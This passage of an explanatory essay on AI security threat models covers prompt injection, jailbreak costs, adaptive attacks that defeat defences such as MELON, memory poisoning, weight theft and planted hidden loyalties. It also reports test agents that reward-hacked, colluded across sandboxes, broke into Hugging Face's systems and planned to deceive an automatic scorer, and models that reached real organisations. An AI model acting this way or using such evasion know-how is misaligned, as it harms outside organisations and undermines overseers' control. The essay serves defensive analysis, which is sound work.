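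(3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 ≈ 2.7

and anything from 2.4 upwards counts as "very likely". Opening a window counts as severe harm because a burglar could climb in, which makes the overall risk "very high". But none of the six factors measures whether anybody wants the outcome. The score shows how easy an attack is, and many easy attacks never happen because they gain the attacker nothing. The study is strong evidence that these assistants were vulnerable in early 2025, but weaker evidence about how many users were likely to suffer an attack.

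The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. In a statement included in the study, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded all 14 on video. Google also said it had since added and internally tested confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers to detect prompt injection. Nassi and colleagues judged that such measures could reduce the risks to between very low and medium. Confirmation is more useful here than in the burglar's case because the real user is there to refuse. It still depends on the user paying attention, and Carlini and colleagues had warned that people get used to security messages and ignore them.

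Audio can also carry this kind of instruction, and Nassi and colleagues include it in their definition of the threat. Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a voicemail in which the caller has included a sentence addressed to the assistant. A correct transcript would contain the instruction, so the caller doesn't have to trick the speech recogniser. If the transcript doesn't mark who said what, the language model may have trouble telling the caller's words from the user's. A model that receives the audio directly could in principle tell the two voices apart, but it might also pick up instructions that the user would hear only as noise.

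## General-purpose assistants and agents

An *agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it act, such as by reading a mailbox, browsing the web, running code or paying with a stored card. The assets that need protecting depend on what each user has connected. An accountant who links company email, client files and a payment card has far more to lose than a student who links only a timetable, even though both use the same product and model.

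If a product offers ten optional connections, users can set it up in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. Some risks arise only when certain connections are combined. To steal a file, an attacker must be able to get instructions to the agent, and the agent must be able to read the file and send its contents to the attacker. An agent that reads strangers' emails and private files but cannot contact anyone meets only the first two conditions. Adding a web browser meets the third, because the agent can request a page from the attacker's server and include the file's text in the address. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out more generally that a series of actions can cause harm even if the agent had permission for each of them.

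The developer therefore cannot write one threat model for the whole product, but could write one for each common set-up or explain what each new connection would let an attacker do. Ordinary software flaws, such as a bug in the program that opens attachments, also belong in the analysis. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues observe in *Breaking agent backbones* that agents entangle such flaws with the weaknesses of language models.

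### Why outside text can redirect an agent

Ordinary software can keep commands apart from data. A program that looks up a customer in a database can send the command and the customer's name separately, so a customer who enters a database command as their name does no damage. Language models have no such separation. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that the user's instructions and the material to work on reach the model as a single stream. In an agent, the process goes roughly like this:

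1. A program around the model, called the wrapper, joins the operator's instructions, the user's request, a list of tools and any documents into one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins and ends.
2. The model processes this text as a series of short pieces called tokens, t₁ to tₙ, and calculates how likely each possible next token is: P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ). Every earlier token can affect the result, whoever wrote it.
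3. Training makes the model more likely to follow text marked as the user's and less likely to follow text inside a document. This is only a learned tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that overcomes it.
4. Developers cannot train the model to ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want it to follow some. "Do what my manager asks in this email" is a reasonable request.
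5. If the model's output has the form of a tool call, the wrapper carries it out, often without notifying the user. It then adds the result to the sequence and runs the model again.

A stranger who gets text into the sequence can therefore influence which tools the agent uses. The tool call contains no record of whose words led to it. Web pages and emails that the agent opens also join the sequence, so one successful instruction can lead the agent to a page containing more instructions. Rescorla concludes that nobody knows how to prevent this robustly, and that doing so may be impossible with current designs.

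### Two attacks with different victims

People often describe two different things as attacks on the model. In misuse, the user attacks the operator or the public, often with a *jailbreak*, a request worded to get past the operator's restrictions. In third-party prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and add that attackers usually use jailbreaks to obtain publicly harmful content, while injections harm particular users, for example by leaking their data or deleting their files.

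A model's *refusal rate*, the share of harmful requests that it declines, measures its resistance to misuse. It doesn't measure resistance to attacks that use ordinary requests. For example, "forward this file to the following address" is an attack if a stranger wrote it, but a user might make the same harmless request every day, and an agent that refused it would be useless.

A model might refuse 99 of 100 requests for help with weapons, yet forward a file in 60 of 100 attempts when instructions hidden in an email tell it to. Making it refuse all 100 weapons requests might not make it any less likely to forward the file. Refusing harmful requests protects against injected instructions only when they ask for something the model would refuse to do for anyone, such as writing malware.

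Reviews of agent security mostly cover injection and related attacks. Chu's survey of 116 papers leaves people's misuse of AI to a separate literature. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) excludes attacks whose only effect is an undesirable text response.

### One agent, three goals

Suppose the office manager of a small building firm has an agent that can read and send her email, open the firm's files, browse the web, run code and pay with the firm's card. Three people want different things from the agent.

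| | Steal a file | Cause a purchase | Obtain forbidden help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A rival who wants to know the firm's next bid | A seller of overpriced printer toner | The manager, who wants to break into a former employer's network |
| Entry point | An email to the manager | A product page that the agent reads | The box where she types her requests |
| Condition for success | The agent finds the bid and sends it where the rival can see it, before bidding closes | The order goes through and nobody cancels it | She gets help that works and that she couldn't easily get elsewhere |
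| Defence that matters most | Limits on where the agent can send data | A spending limit, and confirmation that shows the seller and price | The operator's refusals, filters and monitoring of accounts |

To stop the rival, the limits have to cover every way the agent can send data out. If the agent can email only known contacts but can run code that connects to any server, that code could send the bid to the rival. Asking the manager to confirm each message would help only if she reads what she approves.

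Limits on outgoing data don't stop the toner seller, because an order contains no secrets. Asking the manager to confirm the order catches the overcharge only if she knows the price is too high, since she did ask for toner. The seller's payload is still constrained, because an order for something she never wanted would stand out. But if 200 firms each overpay by $20, the seller makes an extra $4,000 and no firm loses enough to investigate.

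When the manager is the attacker, asking her to confirm actions is useless because she will agree to everything. Cutting off the code tool's access to outside networks would keep the agent from carrying out the break-in directly, but she could copy the code and run it on another computer. The operator can at least suspend her account, but suspension is no threat to the rival or the seller, who don't need accounts.

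### What it costs to get forbidden help

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker in the manager's position would have to spend. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks down into building blocks, wrote software to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. The prompts were requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among other things. The researchers call a jailbreak *universal* if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A model's score is the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak with their software.

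For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain tested, and $24 was enough for cyber attacks alone. The researchers also jailbroke Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The researchers deliberately left some attacks out of the test, and they say that the lack of a known universal jailbreak doesn't certify a model as secure. The prices measure how hard it is to find an attack, not how much harm the answers could do.

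The meaning of these prices depends on whose security is at stake. An operator that wants to keep its own model from being used in a crime has good reason to prefer $14,000 to $58. For the public, the relevant price is the lowest among all the models that could help, because an attacker who fails with one can try another. FAR.AI makes this argument and considers the gap fixable, since other developers already use defences against every weakness it found. Rescorla is less hopeful, because users can still remove the refusals from models whose weights have been released. He would put more effort into limiting the damage downstream, for example by repairing vulnerable software. Both could be right, because better safeguards on hosted models would raise the price there without affecting models that people run themselves.

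The rival and the toner seller can learn nothing from these prices, because they want the agent to send a file or place an order. Safeguards against weapons or hacking are not meant to prevent either action.

### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The original evaluations had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks, or general attack programs not adapted to the defence. Most reported attack success rates near zero.

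In the new attacks, an attacker repeatedly tried texts on the defended model, scored the results and used them to write better texts. In one version, a language model wrote the texts and was trained further with rewards for those that worked. In another, a language model kept altering the most successful texts found so far. A third followed the model's gradient, a method that was less reliable for text than for images. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences by hand in an online competition.

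| Kind of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added prompts | Repeat the user's request after the outside text, mark off trusted text, or add wording chosen to prevent harmful answers | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Teach the model to resist examples of jailbreaks or injections | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Over 90% for three detectors, 71% for a fourth |
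| Secret checks | Test the model in a way the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Up to 95% for one check, every attempt for the other |

On a standard set of injection attacks, repeating the user's request had kept the attacks' success rate as low as 1 per cent. An adaptive attack got round this defence by presenting the malicious action as something the agent had to do first to complete the user's task, so repeating the task gave the agent no reason to skip it.

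One of the secret checks, MELON, runs the agent twice. The second time, it replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from an instruction in the outside text. Without any information about MELON, the attacking program succeeded 76 per cent of the time, because some texts happened to work only in the first run. When given a description of the defence, the program soon found a conditional instruction that told the agent to do nothing unusual if it was only summarising. This raised the success rate to 95 per cent.

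Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure where they could, so the percentages don't show which defence is best. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. The attacking program could see how suspicious the detectors rated each text. The rival who emails the building firm gets no such feedback, but could subscribe to the same agent and practise on it first.

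The results are strong evidence that the original near-zero attack success rates were misleading. The defences still have some value, and Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as a limited protection against unsophisticated attackers. People were still better attackers than automated search in 2025. On a selected set of scenarios, the competitors collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

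Many defences for agents have had no such test. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack, but in only 278 (42 per cent) did the source directly assess whether the safeguard worked. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and also found few evaluations with adaptive attackers. The attacks they examined in detail mostly targeted single agents, so less is known about groups of agents that pass work to each other.

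### Attacks that wait in memory

An injected instruction doesn't have to take effect at once. Truong-Le and colleagues separate *insertion*, when the attacker's text enters the system, from *activation*, when it causes an action. If an agent saves notes for later, activation can come weeks after insertion, and by then the user may not know which document the note came from.

Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, studied memory poisoning in an agent that answers hospital staff's questions about patient records. The agent keeps earlier questions and answers in a memory that all staff share, and uses the most similar ones as examples when it answers a new question. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions. The attacker's questions include a false statement that one patient's data has moved to another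 patient's number. The attacker aims to make the agent store this error and later give a colleague the wrong patient's record.

This case is neither clearly misuse nor clearly injection by an outsider, because the attacker and the victim are both legitimate users. Telling the agent to trust anyone who has logged in would not help. Because the memory is shared, the attack can also affect more people than the "Summarize with AI" buttons, which altered one person's assistant at a time.

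An earlier version of the attack misled agents more than 70 per cent of the time on most datasets. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tried it with one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the false statement, sending two poisoned questions before each test.

| Model | Memory empty at the start | Six genuine entries in memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.94% | 0% |

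Only two of the six genuine entries concerned the patient in question. The genuine entries made such a difference partly because the agent measured similarity by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. They matched a doctor's question more closely because they contain one patient number, as the question does, while the poisoned entries contain two. Doubling the number of poisoned questions made no significant difference.

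The lower figures are weak evidence that a hospital would be safe. A newly admitted patient has no genuine entries yet, so the results for an empty memory may be a better guide in that case. An attacker who knew how the agent chose its examples could also try to word the poisoned entries more like a doctor's question. The test was small, and both models date from 2024. The 6.67 per cent figure does not correspond to a whole number of successes out of 50, so that test apparently used a different number of attempts.

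The same study tried defences that score how trustworthy each entry is before the agent stores or uses it. A strict threshold could reject every entry, leaving the agent without a memory, while a loose one missed subtle attacks. Chu found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, so other researchers have little to compare such results with.

### What counts as a successful attack

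Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that security problems have become harder to define with language models, and therefore harder to solve and evaluate. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, which a program can check. An attack on a chatbot is meant to produce a harmful answer, but "harmful" has no formal definition. For example, if a user types in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is dangerous but the user has gained nothing.

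Researchers commonly ask a second language model to judge from the answers whether an attack succeeded. Many of these judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters answers with a similar model can also get a near-perfect score, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers. People without expertise also find it hard to judge the answers. A defence that refuses everything looks perfectly safe unless the test also measures how useful the model still is, which is hard to do for a system that people use for almost anything.

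Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard to say what a model must never produce, because a user can split a forbidden question into innocent ones. They are replying to the argument that jailbreaks should be easier to deal with than altered images, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs and needn't find the right label for each input.

Their argument is weaker for prompt injection, as they partly concede. The attacker's goal is often clear, and a program can check, for example, whether the agent sent an email it shouldn't have. Searching for the best attack is still hard, because the attacker can write anything and may not see what the agent does between steps.

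The obvious difficulty is how to define "shouldn't have". Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, attempt this by making security a relation between an action and its context:

C = (p, Tr, M, E, S, G)

Here p is the user's request, Tr the agent's actions so far and their results, M its memory, and E the state of the files and services it works with. S is the set of sources whose identity the system has confirmed, and G records who may access what. An action is secure in that context only if it meets four conditions:

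- *Task alignment.* The agent is pursuing an objective that the user's request authorised.
- *Action alignment.* This particular action serves that objective.
- *Source authorisation.* The instructions behind it came from a confirmed source.
- *Data isolation.* No information goes to anyone without permission to have it.

The same instruction to delete a file can be legitimate when it comes from a user clearing out old documents and an attack when it comes from a web page. A detector that checks only the wording has to treat both the same way. Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as a case where the agent follows an unauthorised source and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task.

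The definition fits the rival's case, because the instruction came from a stranger and sending out the bid served none of the manager's purposes. The toner seller's case is harder to classify. The manager probably typed "buy toner", and the overpriced order serves that objective, so no injection has occurred under this definition. But she probably meant "buy toner at a sensible price", which would make the same order an attack.

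The original problem remains for misuse, because the manager has logged in and her request comes from a confirmed source. When the user is the attacker, Siu and colleagues check whether the request conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, such as the operator's. But if the operator's instruction is to refuse harmful requests, someone still has to decide which requests are harmful, and the formal definition doesn't specify that. The framework therefore addresses much of Rando and colleagues' objection for injection but little of it for misuse.

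Applying the four conditions requires knowing which text caused an action, where that text came from and what the user wanted. Siu and colleagues describe ideal functions that would supply this information, much as cryptographers describe an ideal protocol before building a real one, but they don't claim that anyone can implement these functions perfectly. In a running agent, the information has to be inferred from what happens inside a neural network. Researchers who design a test know most of it in advance, because they write both the user's task and the attack. The definition is therefore more useful for evaluating agents than for protecting them.

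### Assuming the model is hostile

Siu and colleagues argue that a defence has to check all four conditions to tell attacks from legitimate requests in cases like the file deletion. A defence can also avoid having to tell them apart, for example by giving the agent no tool for deleting files, so that neither the user nor the web page can make it delete one.

Rescorla recommends treating the model in an agent as "maximally malicious", so that the harm it can do depends mainly on the capabilities people give it. This assumption covers prompt injection, a dishonest model provider, and agents that do damage with no attacker involved.

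For the building firm, this means imagining that the rival chooses every tool call. With the current set-up, the rival could read all the firm's files and email, send them anywhere and spend up to the card's limit. A card with a $200 monthly limit would cap the loss from purchases at that amount each month. The manager could also use one agent to read incoming mail, without access to the bids, and another to work on the bids, without access to mail or the web. The first agent could not then answer a client's question by looking up the bid, which is the sort of task she bought it for. Rescorla accepts that any use of agents involves this trade-off, and expects that making them acceptably secure will take years.

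Restricting an agent's tools also doesn't prevent attacks that succeed through the text of its answer. Rescorla cites 18 research papers, discovered in 2025, that contained hidden instructions, such as telling an AI reviewer to write a positive review. It is unclear whether any of these instructions worked, but a reviewing agent with no tools would have been just as exposed. In the building firm, a supplier's brochure could similarly get the agent to recommend that supplier, and the manager would then place the order herself.

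## Hypothetical general systems

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The term describes what the system can do, but not who runs it, who can send it requests, what it may do without approval or where its operator keeps the weights. Definitions also vary, so people can disagree about whether a given system qualifies.

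A story in which spies copy the weights assumes that the developer kept them secret. One in which a terrorist persuades the system to design a weapon assumes that strangers can use it, and one in which the system shuts down a power grid assumes that somebody connected it to the grid. People who tell such stories often leave these assumptions out. A single one of them, whether the developer publishes the weights, changes what almost every attacker has to do:

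| Attacker's goal | A company keeps the weights in its own data centre | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the weights | The attacker has to break in or recruit an employee | There is nothing to steal |
| Plant a hidden loyalty | The attacker has to influence the training, and outsiders can't examine the result | The attacker can also publish an altered copy, but outsiders can examine it |
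| Obtain dangerous help | The company can refuse, keep records and close accounts | The attacker can remove the refusals |
| Disable the system | An attack on one data centre might be enough | The attacker would have to reach every copy |

A critic could conclude that nobody can say anything useful about the security of AGI until it exists.

### Conditional threat models

The question "is AGI secure?" leaves out the assumptions needed to answer it, but an analyst can state those assumptions and reason from them. A *conditional threat model* does this in the form "if somebody runs the system in this way, then this attacker could reach this goal by these means". It doesn't predict that anyone will run the system that way.

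In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) assumes that the weights of a leading model take up terabytes and that the developer has to keep the model available online. Larger files take longer to steal. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and the data centre limits outgoing data to 10 megabytes a second, a thief needs about 56 hours to copy them, which gives staff time to notice. If a later design achieved the same ability with 20 gigabytes of weights, the thief would need only 33 minutes. Because RAND states its assumption about size, later readers can check whether it still holds.

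Conditional threat models are useful for preparation because some defences take years to build. Suppose that isolating a data centre's network costs $50 million during construction and $300 million afterwards. Isolating it during construction is cheaper on average if the chance of needing the isolation is above 50/300, or about 17 per cent, even before counting what an attacker might do in the meantime. The developer still has to estimate that chance, because the conditional threat model doesn't include it.

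Some conditional claims can be tested before the system exists. A developer could hire people to try to steal a file of random numbers as large as the system's weights would be, since the difficulty of stealing weights hardly depends on what the model can do. A claim that a future system could not break out of its own data centre is much harder to test, because the attacker would be the system itself, which doesn't exist yet, and today's models are only a rough substitute.

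### Stealing the weights

RAND's analysis covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, leaving out tampering, outages and misuse through ordinary access. It focuses on weights partly because a thief who has them avoids most of the expense of building a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas RAND estimated that running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Weights are also easier to protect than most of what goes into a model. An engineer can memorise the model's architecture, and many employees need to know it, but few tasks require anyone to read the full weights.

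RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the skill and resources behind them, and defines five security levels to match. *Security*, a presentation on FAR.AI's website, summarises three of the levels. A developer at level 1 can withstand only amateurs. Level 3 is meant to withstand cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and level 5 is meant to withstand a state that has made the developer a priority target. The classes describe operations rather than kinds of people, so the same intelligence agency could belong in one class for a routine attempt and in a higher one for an all-out effort.

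The levels are informed judgements. RAND interviewed 32 experts about how feasible each method of attack would be for each class. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, and the published scores are rough averages. The classes are also points on a continuum. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which begins to turn level 5 into requirements for data centres, uses similarly cautious wording, describing a system that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by the most capable states.

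A developer could also drop a security level without changing anything. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national programme to reach the highest level, predicts that AI models will make attackers with fewer resources more dangerous. If a small gang can rent the equivalent of a hundred skilled hackers, defences that used to stop it may fail.

Whether protecting the weights is enough depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal who wants to use the model soon needs the weights, but a rival developer with its own data centres might be satisfied with the ideas behind the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to such ideas and identifies 44 ways to obtain them, some as simple as a short conversation or a glance at a screen. It calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive", meaning that it describes how much protection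 an idea would probably need against a given attacker but does not tell developers which ideas to protect.

RAND's 2024 analysis concerns people who want to steal model weights. By August 2026, OpenAI had stated a wider scope in a technical report, written after its own agents had broken into another company. OpenAI advises security teams to assume that AI models may find unknown flaws and attack the controls meant to contain them. It also advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction.

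### Planting a hidden loyalty

A model has a *hidden loyalty* if somebody has trained it to serve one person or group without telling the people who rely on it. Davidson and colleagues discussed this danger in their 2025 work on AI-enabled coups.

A government might use a general system to draft orders, allocate supplies and check officials' reports. If a minister secretly had the system trained to favour him, his orders could go through unquestioned and warnings about him might never reach anyone. In the past he would have needed the cooperation of many officials, any of whom could have refused or talked. The threat therefore depends on how much of the officials' work the government has handed over to the system, and there is little threat if the system only corrects spelling.

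A hidden loyalty is broader than a typical backdoor. The minister doesn't have to send a secret trigger or foresee every situation, because the system can work out what would help him.

Measures against theft don't stop someone from planting a loyalty in a model during training, since the weights never leave the building, and they may make it easier. Suppose 500 employees can reach the weights, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year. The chance of a theft is then about 5 per cent a year. Cutting the number of employees to ten lowers it to 0.1 per cent. But if the same ten people control the training and nobody else can examine it, fewer people might notice a planted loyalty. The developer could avoid this by letting more people inspect the training records without giving them a way to copy the weights. It would also need some check on its executives, who may be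 the attackers and who usually decide what the security staff investigate.

Random testing is a poor way to find a loyalty that rarely affects a system's answers. If the loyalty affects one answer in 100,000, then 10,000 random tests have about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Testers can do better by inventing situations where particular people stand to gain, but they have to guess whom the system favours. An attacker who knows the tests could also train the system to behave normally during them.

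### Dangerous help and deliberate outages

A more capable system can make up for an attacker's lack of skill as well as lack of information. Written instructions for making a poison are of limited use to a person who has never worked in a laboratory. A system that looked at photographs of each stage and corrected mistakes might be much more useful. The attacker would still need the materials and equipment, so a threat model should state what the attacker already has. Otherwise readers can't tell how much the system adds, or whether controlling the sale of the materials would be more effective.

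An attacker who wants to disable the system might be a hostile state, a blackmailer or a protester. The harm depends on who relies on the system. A one-day outage might delay a research group's work, but it could endanger patients if a hospital no longer employed people who knew how to do the work without the system.

Protection against outages can conflict with protection against theft. A developer might keep copies of the weights in three data centres so that the service survives if one fails. If each has a 1 per cent chance a year of failing, independently of the others, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million. But if each also has a 1 per cent chance a year of a theft, the chance that somebody steals a copy is about 3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single data centre.

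The developer may itself need to disable the system in an emergency. OpenAI is building tools to halt tests across the company. A fast, reliable off switch is a sensible defence against a system that misbehaves, but a saboteur who gained control of a similar switch for a public service could shut the service down just as quickly. Requiring three people to approve a shutdown would make sabotage harder, but it would also slow the response when the system misbehaves.

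### When the system acts against its operators

In all four cases, a person wants the harmful outcome. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes misuse, where the user intends the harm, from misalignment, where the AI system itself causes harm by acting against what its developer intended.

This distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Closing a malicious user's account does not fix a system that would cause harm whoever used it. Some cases are hard to classify. The minister's system would knowingly deceive the government, which looks like misalignment, but it would do so because a person had arranged it.

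Nobody can observe an AI system's intent directly, but researchers can see what it does, read any reasoning it writes down, and test whether its behaviour changes when its circumstances do. If it keeps finding new routes to the same outcome as people block the old ones, calling that outcome its goal helps predict what it will do next. This limited sense of "goal" is enough for a threat model, which doesn't need to settle whether the system wants anything in the way a person does. Analysts do need enough evidence to rule out other explanations, such as a misunderstanding or a single lucky route.

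*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, applies the idea of an attacker to training itself. Many plans for making a powerful system safe rely on *helper* models. For example, a helper may score the main system's answers while training adjusts the main system to earn higher scores. The score of an answer y is

score(y) = quality(y) + error(y)

where the error is the helper's mistake. Training raises the score without distinguishing between the two terms. It may produce better answers, or it may find answers that the helper overrates. The essay points out that the "adversary" here may be no more than a simple optimisation procedure, much like the lender's advert-testing software.

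According to the essay, the risk depends on the main system's ability to exploit the helper and its incentive to do so. Ability includes how much computing power the main system has and how much it knows about the helper. The incentive is strongest when the helper supplies the training score, so the essay rates that risk as high. It rates the risk as low to medium when the helper only inspects the finished system, because the system earns nothing during training by fooling it. Inspection can still create some pressure towards exploitation if developers discard every version that fails and keep trying, since they may eventually select one that passes by exploiting a flaw in the inspection.

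Even if better helpers make fewer mistakes, they may still have weaknesses an opponent can find. The essay cites evidence from the board game Go, where researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The opponent won 97 per cent of its games, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. Helpers that judge text may fail in different ways from programs that play Go.

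The essay's subjective estimates, from March 2023, are a 20 per cent chance that researchers will solve this problem before AI transforms society, 45 per cent that they will solve it afterwards and 35 per cent that they never will. It counts the problem as solved if nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe, even if an attacker could always trick a system into giving away 10 per cent more in a trade. Because a complete solution seemed unlikely, the essay favours methods that would still work if some of the helpers had flaws.

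### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. To prove it succeeded, the agent must use the flaw to retrieve a piece of data called the flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

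Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

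Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They had been told to use only the specified flaw, and that any other approach would fail. But many of the tasks were impossible, which neither OpenAI nor the test's designers had intended. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

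The two investigations describe the motive somewhat differently. OpenAI calls the behaviour *reward hacking*, earning a reward without doing the task as intended, and says the agents were looking for solutions online. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By this classification, 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most had both motives. METR's emphasis makes sense for agents that already believed their tasks had no solution.

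The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would read the records of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. According to METR, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. A threat model that correctly stated the agents' goal as "pass the test" would not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face unless it also included this false belief.

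Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, occasionally after other agents had pressured them, so "pass the test" is too simple a description of what individual agents did. A defender who assumed each agent cared only about its own score would have underestimated how well the agents could cooperate.

### Intent and its limits as evidence

OpenAI said early on that the models had not acted with malicious intent. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR found that the agents knew the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task. These statements are compatible, since a burglar who breaks into an office to read an exam paper may not want to damage anything but still knows he isn't allowed in.

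The agents' lack of malice made little difference to what Hugging Face had to protect. They reached private code and some internal data, which violates confidentiality whatever the motive. Motive matters more for predicting what an attacker will do next. One of the most active agents appeared to lose interest when others found no link between Hugging Face's systems and the test, whereas a blackmailer would have had good reason to continue. METR cautions that this agent's record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

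Most of the evidence about the agents' motives comes from the reasoning they wrote down as they worked. They openly discussed deceiving the automatic scorer there, apparently because they didn't expect it to read their reasoning. In every case METR saw, the agents said they wanted to alter the records to trick the scorer, not people. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. This makes it less likely that the agents were secretly working against OpenAI's staff, but written reasoning may not reveal everything that influences a model's behaviour.

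METR's evidence has other limits. The records were too long for three people to read, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found mistakes in its analysis and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from METR's published findings, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

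The FAR.AI essay had described the general pattern. The scorer was a helper that judged the agents, and they looked for ways to exploit it. This case differs in that it happened during a test and the agents reasoned explicitly about what they were doing. But OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training, where models had sometimes earned rewards by going outside a task's intended limits. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program gained access to it and copied it. The training process rewarded the result, and the simple procedure that adjusts a model's weights reinforced a habit that the agents later applied with considerable skill.

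### Where the test was supposed to end

To stop models from getting out, OpenAI ran each agent in an isolated environment without direct internet access, with controls meant to prevent unauthorised connections. But the agents needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared internal service that supplied these. The service had previously unknown flaws, and the agents could use it to reach the internet and each other. An analysis that treated each agent's environment as the whole system would have left out the service that connected them. OpenAI now plans to isolate, restrict or replace such services, and to use several independent controls so that one unknown flaw is not enough to let a model out.

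The people watching for attacks also had trouble recognising one. On 27 June, a security tool detected unusual activity from an earlier run of the same test. Staff traced it to the test and decided they didn't need to stop the run. OpenAI has since acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and is writing rules on which kinds must be reported and who can stop the activity.

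The result also depended on how OpenAI was running the models. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the instructions and software it uses in its public products. These are the company's own preliminary results, but they support the original objection about AGI, because the same weights can be a far greater threat in one deployment than in another. They also show how specific a conditional threat model may have to be. The relevant condition was closer to "if a developer gives persistent agents impossible tasks, removes their usual safeguards and lets them share a service" than to "if a developer tests a capable model", which would have been too vague.

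After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found six affected runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate is low for a random accident, but a developer that runs hundreds of thousands of tests should expect several such runs.

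The models were doing exercises that involved breaking into simulated targets. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, all three wrongly assumed that they were still inside the simulation. If so, these cases are closer to accidents. They are neither misuse nor misalignment under DeepMind's distinction, since no user wanted the harm and the models were trying to follow the test instructions. The organisations affected would still have seen much the same thing as in a deliberate attack. A malicious user could also create that false belief on purpose, by telling an agent that a real company's network is a training exercise.

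Clearer instructions about which systems belong to a test might have prevented the mistake Anthropic describes. They would probably have done less to stop OpenAI's agents, which knew they had gone beyond their task. Reliably blocking access to outside networks would have protected the outside organisations in both cases, and developers can do that without working out what a model intends.

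## How threat models are written in research, industry and law

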